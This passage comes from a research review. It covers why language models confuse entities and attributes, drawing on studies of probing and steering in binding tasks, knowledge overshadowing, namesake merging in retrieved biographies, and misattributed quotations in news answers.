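| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 89% | 91% | 38% | 97% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 89% | 90% | 52% | 94% | 100% |

Steering barely helped in several models, for different reasons. Qwen2.5-14B had few errors to repair. In DeepSeek-Coder, steering toward the correct target repaired only 18% of errors, so the steered location has little influence on that model's answer. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, steering changed answers effectively, but the probe often chose the wrong target. This made 36% of the right answers wrong, which cancelled more than half of the gain from repaired errors. In a separate run on four small models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, steering repaired at most 19%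 of errors, or at most 38% when given the correct target.

Random pushes of the same length repaired only 2% to 18% of errors, so the direction clearly matters. But this doesn't settle the objection, because successful steering doesn't show that the unmodified model relies on that direction. A push can supply an answer that the model wasn't using, or didn't have. In a follow-up, *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, two of the same researchers (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) steered a version of Pythia-1.4B saved early in its training. Pushing towards the correct answer repaired 239 of 298 errors, while pushing towards the probe's answer repaired 56. The two pushes are identical whenever the probe is right, so in at least 183 cases the push produced the correct answer although the probe had not found it in the activations.

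Ravulapalli and Chadha raise another difficulty. A model gives every candidate word a score and outputs the word with the highest. One model might always give "surgeon" a score of 0, and give "forger" −1 when "forger" is correct and −2 when it isn't. It would always answer "surgeon", but anyone who saw both scores could work out the right answer. When this model errs, the information has reached the scores and only the choice of the highest one is wrong, so a probe that finds the right answer hasn't found anything the model failed to pass on to its output.

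They tested this on the fully trained Pythia-1.4B by training one decoder on its last activation and another on its scores. On 193 errors, the activation decoder was right 14% of the time and the score decoder 18%, so the activations had no detectable advantage. However, both results were close to the 17% expected from picking at random among the words in a text with six pairs. The test was weak because both decoders had little training data and were tested on sentence wordings they hadn't seen. The results do suggest that what a decoder learns from one wording may carry over poorly to another.

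Studies of other kinds of errors have had much less success with steering. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, trained probes to recognise false answers to 500 trivia questions. They steered seven models away from falsehood, or towards it, at six strengths. No false answer became correct. They say the probe may have found something that merely accompanies false answers, or they may have steered in the wrong place or by the wrong amount. Steering in the binding task also points to a particular word from the text, whereas a general direction from false to true doesn't specify which answer is true. If the model never learned the fact, it has no correct answer to recover.

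In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) used 400 descriptions of patients, 144 of whom needed urgent attention. Qwen2.5-7B detected 65 of the 144, while a probe on its activations separated urgent from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982. The most successful steering corrected 19 of the 79 misses but undid 4 of the 65 correct detections. Another method, tried on a different model, did no better than random changes.

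The probe result probably overstates how much information about urgency the model held. Physicians had written 132 of the 144 urgent cases for the study, whereas 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A classifier that only distinguished the two sources would have an AUROC of about 0.83. Still, the study suggests that an error can be hard to correct even when a probe can detect the relevant information. Steering seems to work best when the possible answers are in the text and the probe can identify one of them, and even then its success varies greatly between models.

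### Properties that change during a text

Removing objects from boxes gives a clearer case of a model holding information it doesn't use. Tang and colleagues found that models mark a removed object as gone from every box. They also found a more precise signal in the activation of a box's number, from which a probe could read which object had left that box. In CodeLlama-13B, erasing this signal didn't bring the object back into the answer, but erasing the mark on the object's own word did, so the model relied on the less precise mark. The precise signal also faded as more instructions followed, while the mark remained fairly stable.

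In other tests, the current state was hard to read. When a later instruction replaced one of the pairs in Ravulapalli and colleagues' lists, the probe did little better than chance on the model's errors. Telling the model that later instructions override earlier ones didn't help. On the box task, Ravulapalli and Chadha could read the original placement 54% to 87% of the time, but the current state at most 29%. Tang and colleagues' probes were far more accurate, but their task was a yes-or-no classification of each object, where guessing is right 50% of the time.

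*When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) covers conversations in which a user changes a preference several times. In one, the user first prefers to learn visually, later switches to reading, and near the end mentions "visual" again as an earlier choice that no longer applies. Asked for the latest preference, Qwen2.5-7B answered "visual". The researchers call this *stale binding*. The wrong answer is an outdated fact, but the model faces the same problem of choosing between competing links.

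On such errors, a probe gave the current preference an average probability of 85% in Qwen2.5-7B and 82% in Llama-3.1-8B. With shuffled labels, the average was 3% to 6%. The studies used different models, texts and probes, so it is unclear why the current value was so much easier to read here.

Guo and colleagues trace the errors to attention. At the point where Qwen2.5-7B answers, they compared the attention on old values with the attention on the current one. The old values' share was 19 percentage points higher when the model failed than when it succeeded. A simplified model with a single layer shows how this can happen even if the current value has the highest score. If the current value scores 2 and each of *k* old values scores 1, the current value's share is

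e² / (e² + k·e)

The current value's share is 73% with one old value, 48% with three and 25% with eight. It is still present in each case, but three or more old values together outweigh it.

To test whether attention causes the errors, the researchers removed the attention components that favoured old values in Pythia-160M, a small model. This corrected 38% of the old-value errors, while removing randomly chosen components corrected 9%. Removing components gives better evidence than steering about how the model itself works, because it takes away part of the normal computation instead of adding an answer.

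The researchers also increased the model's attention to the current value and reduced its attention to the old ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy rose from 42% to 89%, and every answer that had been right stayed right. A cruder version, which made the same adjustment for every text, barely changed Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy (41% to 42%). Both versions need a separate program to identify the current value first, so the experiment shows how attention affects the answers but isn't a general remedy.

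When a property changes repeatedly, models mostly confuse its earlier and later values, and much less often confuse which entity it belongs to. In a simple test with one variable that kept changing, 331 of Qwen2.5-7B's 333 errors were old values of that variable. Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, gave 39 models lists in which 46 categories, such as "musical instrument", kept receiving new values. The models named the latest value 94% of the time with three values per category, and 3% of the time with 300, though they could still name the first value 25% of the time. Of the errors about the latest value, 56% were earlier values from the same category and under 1% came from another category. In most of the rest, the model gave no value. The gap between recall of the first and latest values varied a lot across models, and Claude Opus 4.5 recalled both about equally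 well.

A model can mix up which variable a value belongs to when another variable appears close to the question. In some of Guo and colleagues' conversations, the last update before the question concerned a different preference, such as music instead of food. Qwen2.5-7B then gave an old value of the right preference in 16.0% of cases and a value of the wrong preference in 16.5%. When the text repeated the old value near the question, old-value errors rose to at least 75%.

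Models can still follow changes well in some settings. In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, Oh and Demberg (2026) identified a small group of attention components in Gemma and Llama models that passes on an updated link and uses it when a question names the entity. Large models were nearly perfect on Drożdż and Heilbron's short stories about tidying a room.

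The same stories show that the way researchers test a model can hide what it has tracked. Drożdż and Heilbron compared OLMo 2 models before and after training to follow instructions. This training raised accuracy on direct questions about an object's location by up to 52 percentage points. It did not improve how often the models assigned a higher probability to a correct continuation of the story than to an incorrect one. The smaller models could apparently track the objects before they could answer questions about them.

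Much stronger models still make many errors when they have to track long chains of changes. Guo and colleagues wrote logs of 2,048 operations in which, for example, parcels moved between numbered slots, and asked what was in one slot at the end. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18, although nine of Opus's failures were responses that hit the length limit. Given only the final state, both models answered all 40 correctly. Unlike with the changed preferences, the text may never state a slot's final contents, so the model has to work them out from the sequence of moves. Nobody outside the companies can probe these models to see how far they get.

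## How people get mixed up in biographies

In the cases so far, the facts were in the prompt. If someone asks a model for a biography of Anna Berg and gives it nothing else, the model has to retrieve the facts from its weights using only her name. It can mix people up in three ways. It may combine facts about several women called Anna Berg. It may also give a famous person's facts in place of those of someone less well known. And if it searches the web first, it may find pages about several Anna Bergs and merge them.

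### From a name to its facts

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how two early language models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by". They used about 1,200 prompts per model, all of which the model completed correctly (here with "Apple"). Recall took three steps:

1. In the early layers, the model adds a lot of related information to the activation of the name's last token.
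2. Information about the relation ("is owned by") reaches the last token of the prompt.
3. In later layers, attention at that last token picks the matching attribute out of the name's activation.

To see what the first step adds, the researchers converted the name's activation into a list of the highest-scoring words. For "Joe Montana", GPT-J's list included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback". In the later layers, nearly half of the top 50 words, not counting common ones, also occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. When the researchers switched off ten early MLPs (the part of each layer that processes every token separately) in GPT-2, this share fell by about 88%. Switching off attention instead lowered it by less than 30%.

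For the other two steps, they blocked the prompt's last token from attending to earlier words. Blocking the name in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking the rest of the prompt cut it by 35% to 45%, and did so at earlier layers, which suggests that information about the relation reaches the last token first. In 68% of GPT-2's prompts, the model's answer was the top word in the attention output of at least one layer. Before attention extracted it, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average among the words the name's activation favoured.

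When a model reads a person's name, it retrieves a lot of related information, and the question determines which part it uses. Some of that information isn't about the person. GPT-2's top words for Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta", but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok".

This matters for people who share a name. Tokens can't draw on later words, so two prompts that are identical up to and including "Dick Hanley" give the name the same activation, whichever Dick Hanley the user means. Anything the model recalls about either man at that point has to come from that activation. A description before the name ("the swimmer Dick Hanley") can change what the activation contains, and one after it can change which facts the model extracts. Geva and colleagues didn't study shared names or wrong answers, so it is unclear how well a model keeps two namesakes' facts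 apart inside one activation.

### Recognising a name without knowing the person

A model's activations also indicate whether it recognizes a name. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that represents each activation as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Across all four kinds of entity, one feature was active almost only on known names, such as "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another almost only on unknown ones, such as "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

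These features affect whether the model answers. When the researchers strengthened the "unknown" feature in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, it declined nearly all of their questions about unknown entities, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Removing the feature from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it led the model to make up an answer about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist.

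The features also act on the third step of recall. The attention components that fetch attributes attend more to a known name than to an unknown one, and strengthening the "unknown" feature reduced their attention even to known names. But the researchers controlled refusals by adding vectors about twice as long as the activations themselves, which shows what the features can do, not how much they matter in normal use. The effects were also weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

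Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, a circuit makes the model reply that it doesn't have enough information. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, suppresses this circuit, and the model answers. The unfamiliar name Michael Batkin leaves the circuit active, so the model declines to say which sport Batkin plays. When the researchers switched on the "known answer" features, the model fairly consistently answered that Batkin plays chess.

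The same misfire can happen without any intervention. According to Anthropic, the model may recognise a name but know nothing else about the person. If recognition still suppresses the default refusal, the model goes on to produce a plausible answer that is false. (The researchers add that their method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.)

A shared name seems like an easy way to trigger this. Any model will recognise the name of a dentist called Michael Jordan, but will associate it mostly with basketball. If the signal responds to the name rather than the person, the model will answer a question about the dentist when it should decline. The answer would be a binding error if it used a detail from the player's life, and a fabrication if the detail was made up. Neither study tested namesakes, so this is a guess.

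### When better-known facts win

Two people don't need to have the same name for their facts to get mixed up. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, studied questions that set two conditions, *A* and *B*. *Overshadowing* occurs when the model answers almost as if only one of them were there:

p(answer | A, B) ≈ p(answer | A)

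For example, when asked for outstanding female AI scientists, the open model Olmo-7B included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio in its answers. Both are AI scientists, but they are men, so the model missed the "female" condition.

To test whether imbalance in the training data causes this, the researchers trained five existing models further on made-up facts. Each training set contained two kinds of question that shared most of their wording but had different answers, and one kind was 10 to 100 times as common as the other. They then asked the rare kind and counted how often the model gave the common kind's answer. Some models learn the common answer better than others, so they divided by how often the model gave that answer when it was right:

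R = (common answer given to the rare question) / (common answer given to the common question)

If a model gives the common answer to 90% of the common questions and 63% of the rare ones, R is 63/90, or 70%. The table shows R for questions about when and where events happened.

| Model | Time, 10:1 | Time, 100:1 | Place, 10:1 | Place, 100:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 46% | 71% | 51% | 74% |
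| Mistral-7B | 37% | 59% | 50% | 71% |
| GPT-J-6B | 24% | 46% | 29% | 76% |
| Phi-2 (2.8B) | 23% | 50% | 33% | 68% |
| Pythia-410M | 17% | 26% | 30% | 60% |

The rare answers were in the training data too, and nothing in the data contradicted them. A model can therefore mix up facts even if everything it learned from was correct.

#### A formula for the error rate

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, went on to train models from scratch on sequences of random tokens, where they could control everything. They varied three quantities one at a time. *P* is how many times more often the common fact appears than the rare one. *S* is the size of the model. *L* compares the length of the whole question with the length of the part that distinguishes it:

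L = (shared tokens + distinguishing tokens) / distinguishing tokens

A model completed "A famous singer in North Korea is" with "Kim Jong Un". In this prompt, "singer" counts as the one distinguishing token out of seven, so *L* is 7.

The error rate rose in a straight line with the logarithm of each quantity. For *P*, the formula is

R(P) = α · log(P / P_c)

where α is the slope and P_c is the ratio at which the predicted rate is zero. The formulas for *L* and *S* have the same form, with their own constants. Suppose R is 20% at a ratio of 10:1 and 50% at 100:1. Every tenfold increase then adds 30 points and every doubling adds about 9, so the formula predicts 59% at 200:1. It also predicts more than 100% beyond about 4,600:1, so it can hold only over a limited range. The researchers tested ratios up to 100:1.

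They then trained existing models further on ordinary sentences and used the formula to predict the models' error rates. On average, the predictions were off by 8% of the actual rate, so a true rate of 50% might be predicted as 54%. That is good agreement, but in these experiments they knew exactly how often each fact appeared. Nobody can count this reliably for a real person in a commercial model's training data, and Zhang and colleagues leave the problem open.

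The effect of size is less certain. Both papers conclude that larger models overshadow more, and *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* (2025) reaches the same conclusion in a follow-up that also considers the total amount of training data. But in the 2024 paper's test with random tokens, the trend was uneven within a single family of models. Averaged over all ratios, R was 77% for the smallest Pythia model (160 million parameters) and 82% for the largest (2.8 billion), but at 100:1 the smallest had the higher rate, 96% against 93%. The trained models in both papers had at most 13 billion parameters, so the trend may not extend to today's largest models.

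Large models can still make the mistake, though the evidence here is only one example. Zhang and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, who wrote *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*. It named Kaplan, who wrote a better-known paper on scaling laws, instead of Yi Tay.

#### Bringing the rarer fact back

The rarer fact is often still available to the model. To bring it out, the researchers remove the overshadowed word from the question and see how the probabilities change. If X is the full question and X′ is the question without that word, the basic score of an answer *y* is

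score(y) = log p(y | X) − log p(y | X′)

Suppose someone asks a model for a famous African researcher in machine learning. In this invented example, the model gives Yoshua Bengio a probability of 0.40 and a researcher who is African 0.10. Without the word "African", the probabilities are 0.50 and 0.01. Each name's score is the log of its probability with the word divided by its probability without it. Bengio scores log(0.40/0.50), or about −0.2, and the other researcher scores log(0.10/0.01), or about 2.3, so the African researcher ranks higher.

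On the researchers' own test with made-up token sequences, this method raised Llama-2-7B's accuracy from 21% to 47% and Mistral-7B's from 22% to 50%. So for about a quarter of the questions, the models had the right answer but ranked it too low, much like the pairings in Pythia-1.4B that were readable but unused.

The experiments varied events, places, times and descriptions, but none tested two people with the same name. Their results may still apply to namesakes. In a question about "Anna Berg the forger", the name would be the shared part and "the forger" the short distinguishing part. The model could overlook that short part and describe a famous surgeon called Anna Berg instead.

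### A true claim about each of two men

A model can still mix people up when it searches for information first, because the pages it finds may be about different people with the same name. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) appears to be the first systematic test of this problem. Its dataset, AmbigBio, contains 500 ambiguous names from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list all the articles that share a title. Each name belongs to 4.6 entities on average.

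For each name, a search program retrieved the five most relevant 100-word passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. Five language models then had to write a biography using only these passages and cite them. The researchers kept the article titles in the prompt, including labels such as "(swimmer)", so the models often had an explicit hint that the passages were about different people.

One name was Dick Hanley. Wikipedia has an article about a swimmer of that name, born in 1936, and another about an American football player who died on 16 December 1970. Llama-2-13B-chat wrote about a single Dick Hanley who was born in 1936 and died in 1970. A shorter invented biography shows the problem:

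"Dick Hanley, born in 1936, was a swimmer who also played American football. He died on 16 December 1970."

| Claim | Swimmer's page | Footballer's page |
|---|---|---|
| He was born in 1936 | Supported | Not supported |
| He was a swimmer | Supported | Not supported |
| He played American football | Not supported | Supported |
| He died on 16 December 1970 | Not supported | Supported |

A reader would conclude that an athlete who both swam and played football died at 33 or 34. No such man existed. Wikipedia supports every claim, but the claims are about more than one person.

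The usual way to score such a text is FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023. A language model splits the text into short claims, and a checker looks up each one separately:

FActScore = claims that any page supports / all claims

Here all four claims are true, so the score is 100%. The method assumes that a text is true if each of its claims is true, which fails when "he" refers to different men in different claims. Citations don't help either. A common measure of citation quality checks whether the cited page supports each statement, and here a model could cite the right page every time.

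Chiang and Lee changed the score in two ways. They first group the claims by the person that a reader with no other knowledge would think they describe. They then find the Wikipedia article that best matches each group and check the group's claims against that article only:

D-FActScore = claims that their group's matched page supports / all claims

The invented biography reads as if it were about one man, so all four claims form a single group. Two claims fit the swimmer and two fit the footballer, so the score is 50% whichever article the checker uses.

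Now suppose the text says, "Dick Hanley, born in 1936, was a swimmer. Another Dick Hanley, who played American football, died on 16 December 1970." The facts are the same, but a reader can tell there are two men. The claims form two groups, each with its own article, and both scores are 100%. A model can write about several people without lowering its D-FActScore, as long as the text doesn't make them look like one person.

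Like FActScore, it gives every claim the same weight. If a biography has 20 claims and one is a namesake's criminal conviction, it can score 95%, even though people have sued over this kind of mistake.

### How often the models mixed people up

Three annotators scored 100 biographies from each of three models. For each one, they also counted how many people a reader would think it described and how many it actually drew on.

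| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People a reader would see | People in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Tulu-2-13B | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.0 | 1.7 |

Llama's answers nearly always looked like a single biography, but they combined facts about 1.7 people on average. ChatGPT usually described each namesake separately, but its score still fell by six points when the annotators required all the claims in a group to be true of the same person.

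The two scores also rank the models differently, with Llama ahead of Tulu on FActScore but behind it on D-FActScore. Chiang and Lee explain that Llama tended to copy sentences from the passages, which keeps each claim accurate, while Tulu copied less but was better at telling the people apart. A developer who relied on FActScore alone would have chosen Llama, even though it mixed people up more.

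In one biography, a model began with John Hemming, an explorer and historian born in 1935, then added the schooling of a second John Hemming and the physics degree of a third. The biography scored 100% on FActScore and 71% on D-FActScore.

The researchers also automated the scoring, using GPT-3.5 to split and group the claims, and applied it to all 500 names. The gap between the two scores was 8.6 points for Llama-2-13B-chat, 8.4 for Llama-2-70B-chat, 5.7 for Tulu, 2.3 for Vicuna-7B and 1.5 for ChatGPT. These gaps are smaller than the "over 10%" in the paper's abstract. They probably understate the problem, because on the texts that people had also scored, the automatic method gave Llama-2-13B-chat a D-FActScore of 86.4%, eight points higher than the annotators did. Its scores for individual texts still correlated fairly well with theirs (0.75).

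Llama's 70-billion-parameter version scored only 0.4 points higher than the 13-billion one. The gain was small mostly because the larger model included more people without separating them properly. Adding examples with ambiguous names to the prompt didn't consistently help.

This test also offers some evidence against a general tendency to favour famous people. When the passages covered several namesakes and the model wrote about just one, it chose the one with the most-viewed Wikipedia page in 45% to 55% of cases. Picking at random between two people would give 50%, so fame made little difference. The result may not apply to biographies written from memory, where the model has no passage about the less famous person.

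### Putting the person into the claim

D-FActScore needs a source that is already sorted by person, as Wikipedia is. Elsewhere on the web, a checker would first have to work out which pages are about which person. Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, instead rewrite each claim so that it identifies its subject. A checker can then compare the claim with any document.

The paper's example is a biography of Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer, which also credits her with a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. Taken alone, "Ann Jansson was a medallist" looks true, because a page about a different Ann Jansson supports it. That page doesn't support "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer, was a medallist". Similarly, if a biography introduces Dick Hanley as a swimmer, the claim about his death becomes "Dick Hanley, the swimmer, died on 16 December 1970", which is false. The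 method would have more trouble with the invented biography above, which calls him both a swimmer and a footballer, because the rewriting step would have to choose one description.

A *molecular fact* must be clear on its own, identifying the people, events and other details it is about, and it must add as little as possible. Of the clear rewrites, the best is the one that the most documents would support. Adding Jansson's date of birth and her club would leave no doubt about who is meant, but many pages about her won't give her birthday, so a checker may reject a true claim.

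To produce such claims, GPT-4 Turbo first names the subject and judges from its own knowledge whether several people share that name. If so, it picks a type of detail that tells them apart, such as profession or birth year, and adds that detail from the biography. It may miss a namesake who is not part of that knowledge.

Gunjal and Durrett tested this on 726 claims from AmbigBio that people had already checked. They counted a verdict as correct only if it matched the human verdict and, for supported claims, relied on the right person's page. They compared molecular facts with the original claims and with claims rewritten using either a simple instruction to make the claim stand alone or a more cautious prompt from SAFE, an earlier fact-checking system.

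| Version of the claims | All claims | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.7% | 77.5% | 22.4% | 7.6 |
| Simple rewriting | 76.2% | 84.3% | 33.6% | 15.6 |
| SAFE rewriting | 73.4% | 81.3% | 31.9% | 9.9 |
| Molecular facts | 74.7% | 81.5% | 38.8% | 15.0 |

All three methods helped. Simple rewriting was the most accurate overall, but molecular facts did best on unsupported claims, which matter most for catching mix-ups. Even with molecular facts, the checker wrongly accepted about 61% of unsupported claims, so rewriting alone is far from enough to make automatic checking reliable for people who share a name.

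The researchers also checked 25 claims by hand, because accuracy doesn't show whether a claim contains more detail than it needs. Of the molecular facts, 13 had the right amount of detail, 6 had too much and 6 were still ambiguous. SAFE never added too much detail but left 19 claims ambiguous. Simple rewriting added too much to 14. With so few claims, only the larger differences are informative.

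Too much detail makes it harder to see which part of a text is wrong. For example, "The album was released in 2018" might be rewritten to call the album "the *Blackpink in Your Area* compilation album". If a page confirms the date but doesn't mention that the album is a compilation, the checker will reject the whole claim, and the date will look wrong. In a separate experiment on 812 claims, the researchers generated pages that left out one such detail. They estimate that unnecessary additions could cause this problem for 1.7% of claims with SAFE rewriting and 9.6% with simple rewriting, but they didn't test molecular facts. A biography can contain dozens of claims, so even the lower rate could produce an error in many texts.

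Later systems still use this kind of rewriting. *Cross-lingual Biography Enrichment via Claim Extraction and Alignment* (2026) includes a prompt that requires a model to complete partial names, spell out abbreviations and consider whether a sentence has more than one reading. If the model can't rewrite the sentence so that it is clear on its own, it has to report that instead of guessing.

### Current models with web search

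The models in AmbigBio date from 2023, and current ones are far more capable. No 2025 or 2026 test was found of current models searching the web and then writing about people who share a name, though one may exist, so it is unknown how often today's assistants merge such people. Current models may separate them more reliably, as ChatGPT did in 2023. But ordinary web pages rarely carry labels such as "(swimmer)", and Chiang and Lee expected the task to be harder on the open web than on Wikipedia.

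The closest recent work tests parts of the problem. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) measures whether 36 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, recognise particular people. Each prompt identifies the person by role, affiliation and field, and the models get credit only for specific facts beyond those. For 80 people credited in GPT-5's documentation, all given the same description, the models scored no better than the test's synthetic baseline. Generic statements earn no credit, so the low score doesn't show whether the models admitted ignorance or padded their answers.

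*When Names Cross Scripts* (2026) tests only whether models can tell who a name refers to. A model gets 396 pairs of names from the history of the Mongol world and has to decide whether the names in each pair refer to the same person. In half the pairs, they do. The other half includes identical names that belonged to different people, which a model can't tell apart by spelling alone.

Some developers guard against mixing people up before any writing starts. *mimeo* (2026), a tool that gathers an expert's public work from the web, first runs one search and one model call to check whether the name is ambiguous. If it is, the tool lets the user pick the person.

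## Quotations credited to the wrong person

Models can also confuse people whose names are nothing alike. In 2025, the Lithuanian broadcaster LRT asked ChatGPT about Ukraine's minerals deal. ChatGPT quoted President Volodymyr Zelensky as calling the deal "balanced and fair", but those words came from Yulia Svyrydenko, then the economy minister. LRT asked the question for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study that the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, ran with the BBC.

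### Which quotation errors are binding errors

The EBU's companion guide, *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), collects mistakes that journalists found in the answers. The mistakes involving quotations fall roughly into four kinds.

| Error | Example | Binding error? |
|---|---|---|
| Real quotation, wrong speaker | ChatGPT credited Svyrydenko's "balanced and fair" to Zelensky | Yes |
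| Altered quotation | Justin Trudeau said "It's a very stupid thing to do", and ChatGPT quoted him as saying "stupid trade war" | No |
| Invented quotation | Perplexity quoted a Birmingham City Council spokesperson in words that nobody could find anywhere | No |
| Missing credit | Perplexity quoted the European Parliament on Türkiye without saying whose words they were | No |

Only the Svyrydenko error is a misattribution. Trudeau did make a remark like the one in the answer, and the Parliament's words were not credited to anyone.

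Real answers often don't fit the table neatly. Perplexity also changed the ending of the Parliament's statement. The Trudeau error may be partly a binding error. Several news outlets had written that he denounced a "stupid" trade war, and Radio-Canada's evaluator thought ChatGPT probably got the phrase from them. If so, ChatGPT presented the reporters' summary as Trudeau's own words.

It can also be hard to tell whether a quotation is invented or comes from somewhere else. Gemini described Viktor Orbán, in quotation marks, as "Putin's bridgehead in the EU", but the page it cited doesn't contain the phrase. The toolkit lists this as an apparent fabrication. But if a politician had used the phrase elsewhere, the quotation would be real and only the cited source would be wrong.

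The toolkit's category for wrong speakers is slightly broader than misattribution. It includes an answer in which Perplexity quoted a "commentator" without mentioning that this person was a cousin of US Vice President JD Vance. The omission is misleading, but Perplexity still credited the quotation to the right person.

AI models can also credit an opinion to the wrong source without using quotation marks. Copilot confused a speaker with the outlet when it credited ZDFheute, a German news service, with the claim that climate change had raised the risk of forest fires around Los Angeles. The claim came from Clair Barnes, a researcher at Imperial College London. Gemini listed the Swedish broadcaster SVT among Orbán's critics, although the criticism wasn't SVT's. Errors like these can damage a broadcaster's reputation for impartiality, and a false quotation can also have legal consequences.

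### Choosing a speaker or recalling an author

Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of attribution in *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*. In closed-world attribution, the model chooses the speaker from a text, such as which of five characters in a novel speaks a particular line. In open-world attribution, it sees only the quotation and has to name the author from memory.

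A model that credits a line to the wrong character in a novel it is reading has failed at in-context binding. If it names the wrong author from memory, it may have confused two authors, or it may be guessing because it never learned who wrote the line and so has no stored link between the line and an author.

### Naming authors from memory

Berman and colleagues built a dataset called AttriBench to test how well models name a quotation's author from memory, and whether accuracy differs between demographic groups. They started from a collection of 500,000 quotations in which 82% of the authors were White and 64% were men. White men were also better known, with about three times as many Google results per name as Black women. Models name famous authors correctly more often, so comparing the groups directly would partly have measured fame.

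To avoid this, the researchers matched authors by fame, which they measured as the base-10 logarithm of the number of Google results for each name, so a name with 100,000 results scores 5. For each author in the smallest group, they looked for an author with a similar score in each of the other groups. They then took the same number of quotations from each of these four authors, up to ten per author. They repeated this 100 times in random order and kept the version with the best combination of size and balance.

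This produced two datasets. One has 7,964 quotations by 2,968 authors, divided equally between Black women, Black men, White women and White men. The other has 7,656 quotations by 3,324 Asian, Black, Latino and White authors. In the first, the average scores of the four groups differ by at most 0.0017, which corresponds to a difference of about 0.4% in the number of results. The authors in each individual match differ much more, and one typically has about twice as many results as the other.

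Google results are an imperfect measure of fame, partly because an obscure poet who shares a name with a film star will look famous. Berman and colleagues think such confusion is rare among the public figures in their data. They also counted how often the names appear in Dolma, a large collection of text for training language models, and the two measures were fairly well correlated (0.85 and 0.77).

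The researchers showed the quotations to 11 models and asked them to name the author in at most one sentence. They turned reasoning off, except in GPT-OSS-120B, which they set to its lowest level. GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet did best, with about 25% to 27% correct on the first dataset and 21% to 23% on the second. At least six models stayed below 10%.

Those figures leave open whether a model that failed gave a wrong name or no name at all. The paper's appendix reports how often each model gave no name, for example because it said it didn't know. The rest can be worked out by subtraction:

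wrong name = 100% − right name − no name

The table applies this to three models on the first dataset. The groups are the same size, so the "no name" figure is a simple average of the four.

| Model | Right name | No name | Wrong name |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 26.7% | 13.0% | 60.3% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 22.5% | 11.0% | 66.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.7% | 25.5% | 72.8% |

GPT-5.1 gave a wrong name more than twice as often as the right one. When it failed to identify the author, it named someone else 82% of the time.

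In most of these errors, the model seems not to have known who the author was and to have guessed. All the models were more accurate with more famous authors, as one would expect if they had never learned many of the quotations by lesser-known ones. Berman and colleagues suggest that a model may pick an author because the quotation sounds like something that person would say. The prompt was also a request for a name, with no mention that the model could decline.

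The dataset also leaves out some of the quotations most likely to cause confusion, because the researchers dropped any quotation that the original collection listed under several authors. This made the answers used for scoring more reliable, but it removed cases where a model might have learned to link the same quotation to competing authors.

Berman and colleagues report only that the names were wrong, not which names the models gave. If the models repeatedly credited obscure writers' lines to a famous writer on the same subject, that would resemble the overshadowing that Zhang and colleagues found with other facts. But some of the 60% may be real confusion between two authors, and some of the names may not belong to real people.

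#### Gaps between groups

In the first dataset, all 11 models were significantly more accurate for White men than for any other group. The gap was about ten percentage points for GPT-5.1 and Claude. Accuracy was consistently lowest for Black women. In the second dataset, ten models were most accurate for White authors, and nine models were at least twice as accurate for White authors as for Latino and Asian authors.

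Part of the gap comes from missing names. GPT-5.1 gave no name for 8.9% of the quotations by White men and 16.0% of those by Black women.

The matching makes fame an unlikely explanation. The researchers also checked how often 3,188 of the quotations appeared online with their authors' names, and found similar numbers for all four groups. The cause is still unclear. A model that recalls fewer of Black women's quotations and guesses the rest would produce the same gap, so the gap isn't evidence that models confuse Black women with other authors.

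#### When the prompt contains the author

In another version of the test, the researchers added five quotations and their authors to the prompt: the quotation in question and the four most similar ones in the dataset. The models then had to choose from a few names instead of recalling the author, and they were nearly perfect when asked directly.

The choice was easy because the quotation appeared word for word next to its author, with a similarity score of 1.0. The result shows that the models could copy the right name even with the other names present. It doesn't show that they previously had no idea who wrote the quotation, because supplying the author would correct a model that had confused two writers just as well as one that had never heard of either.

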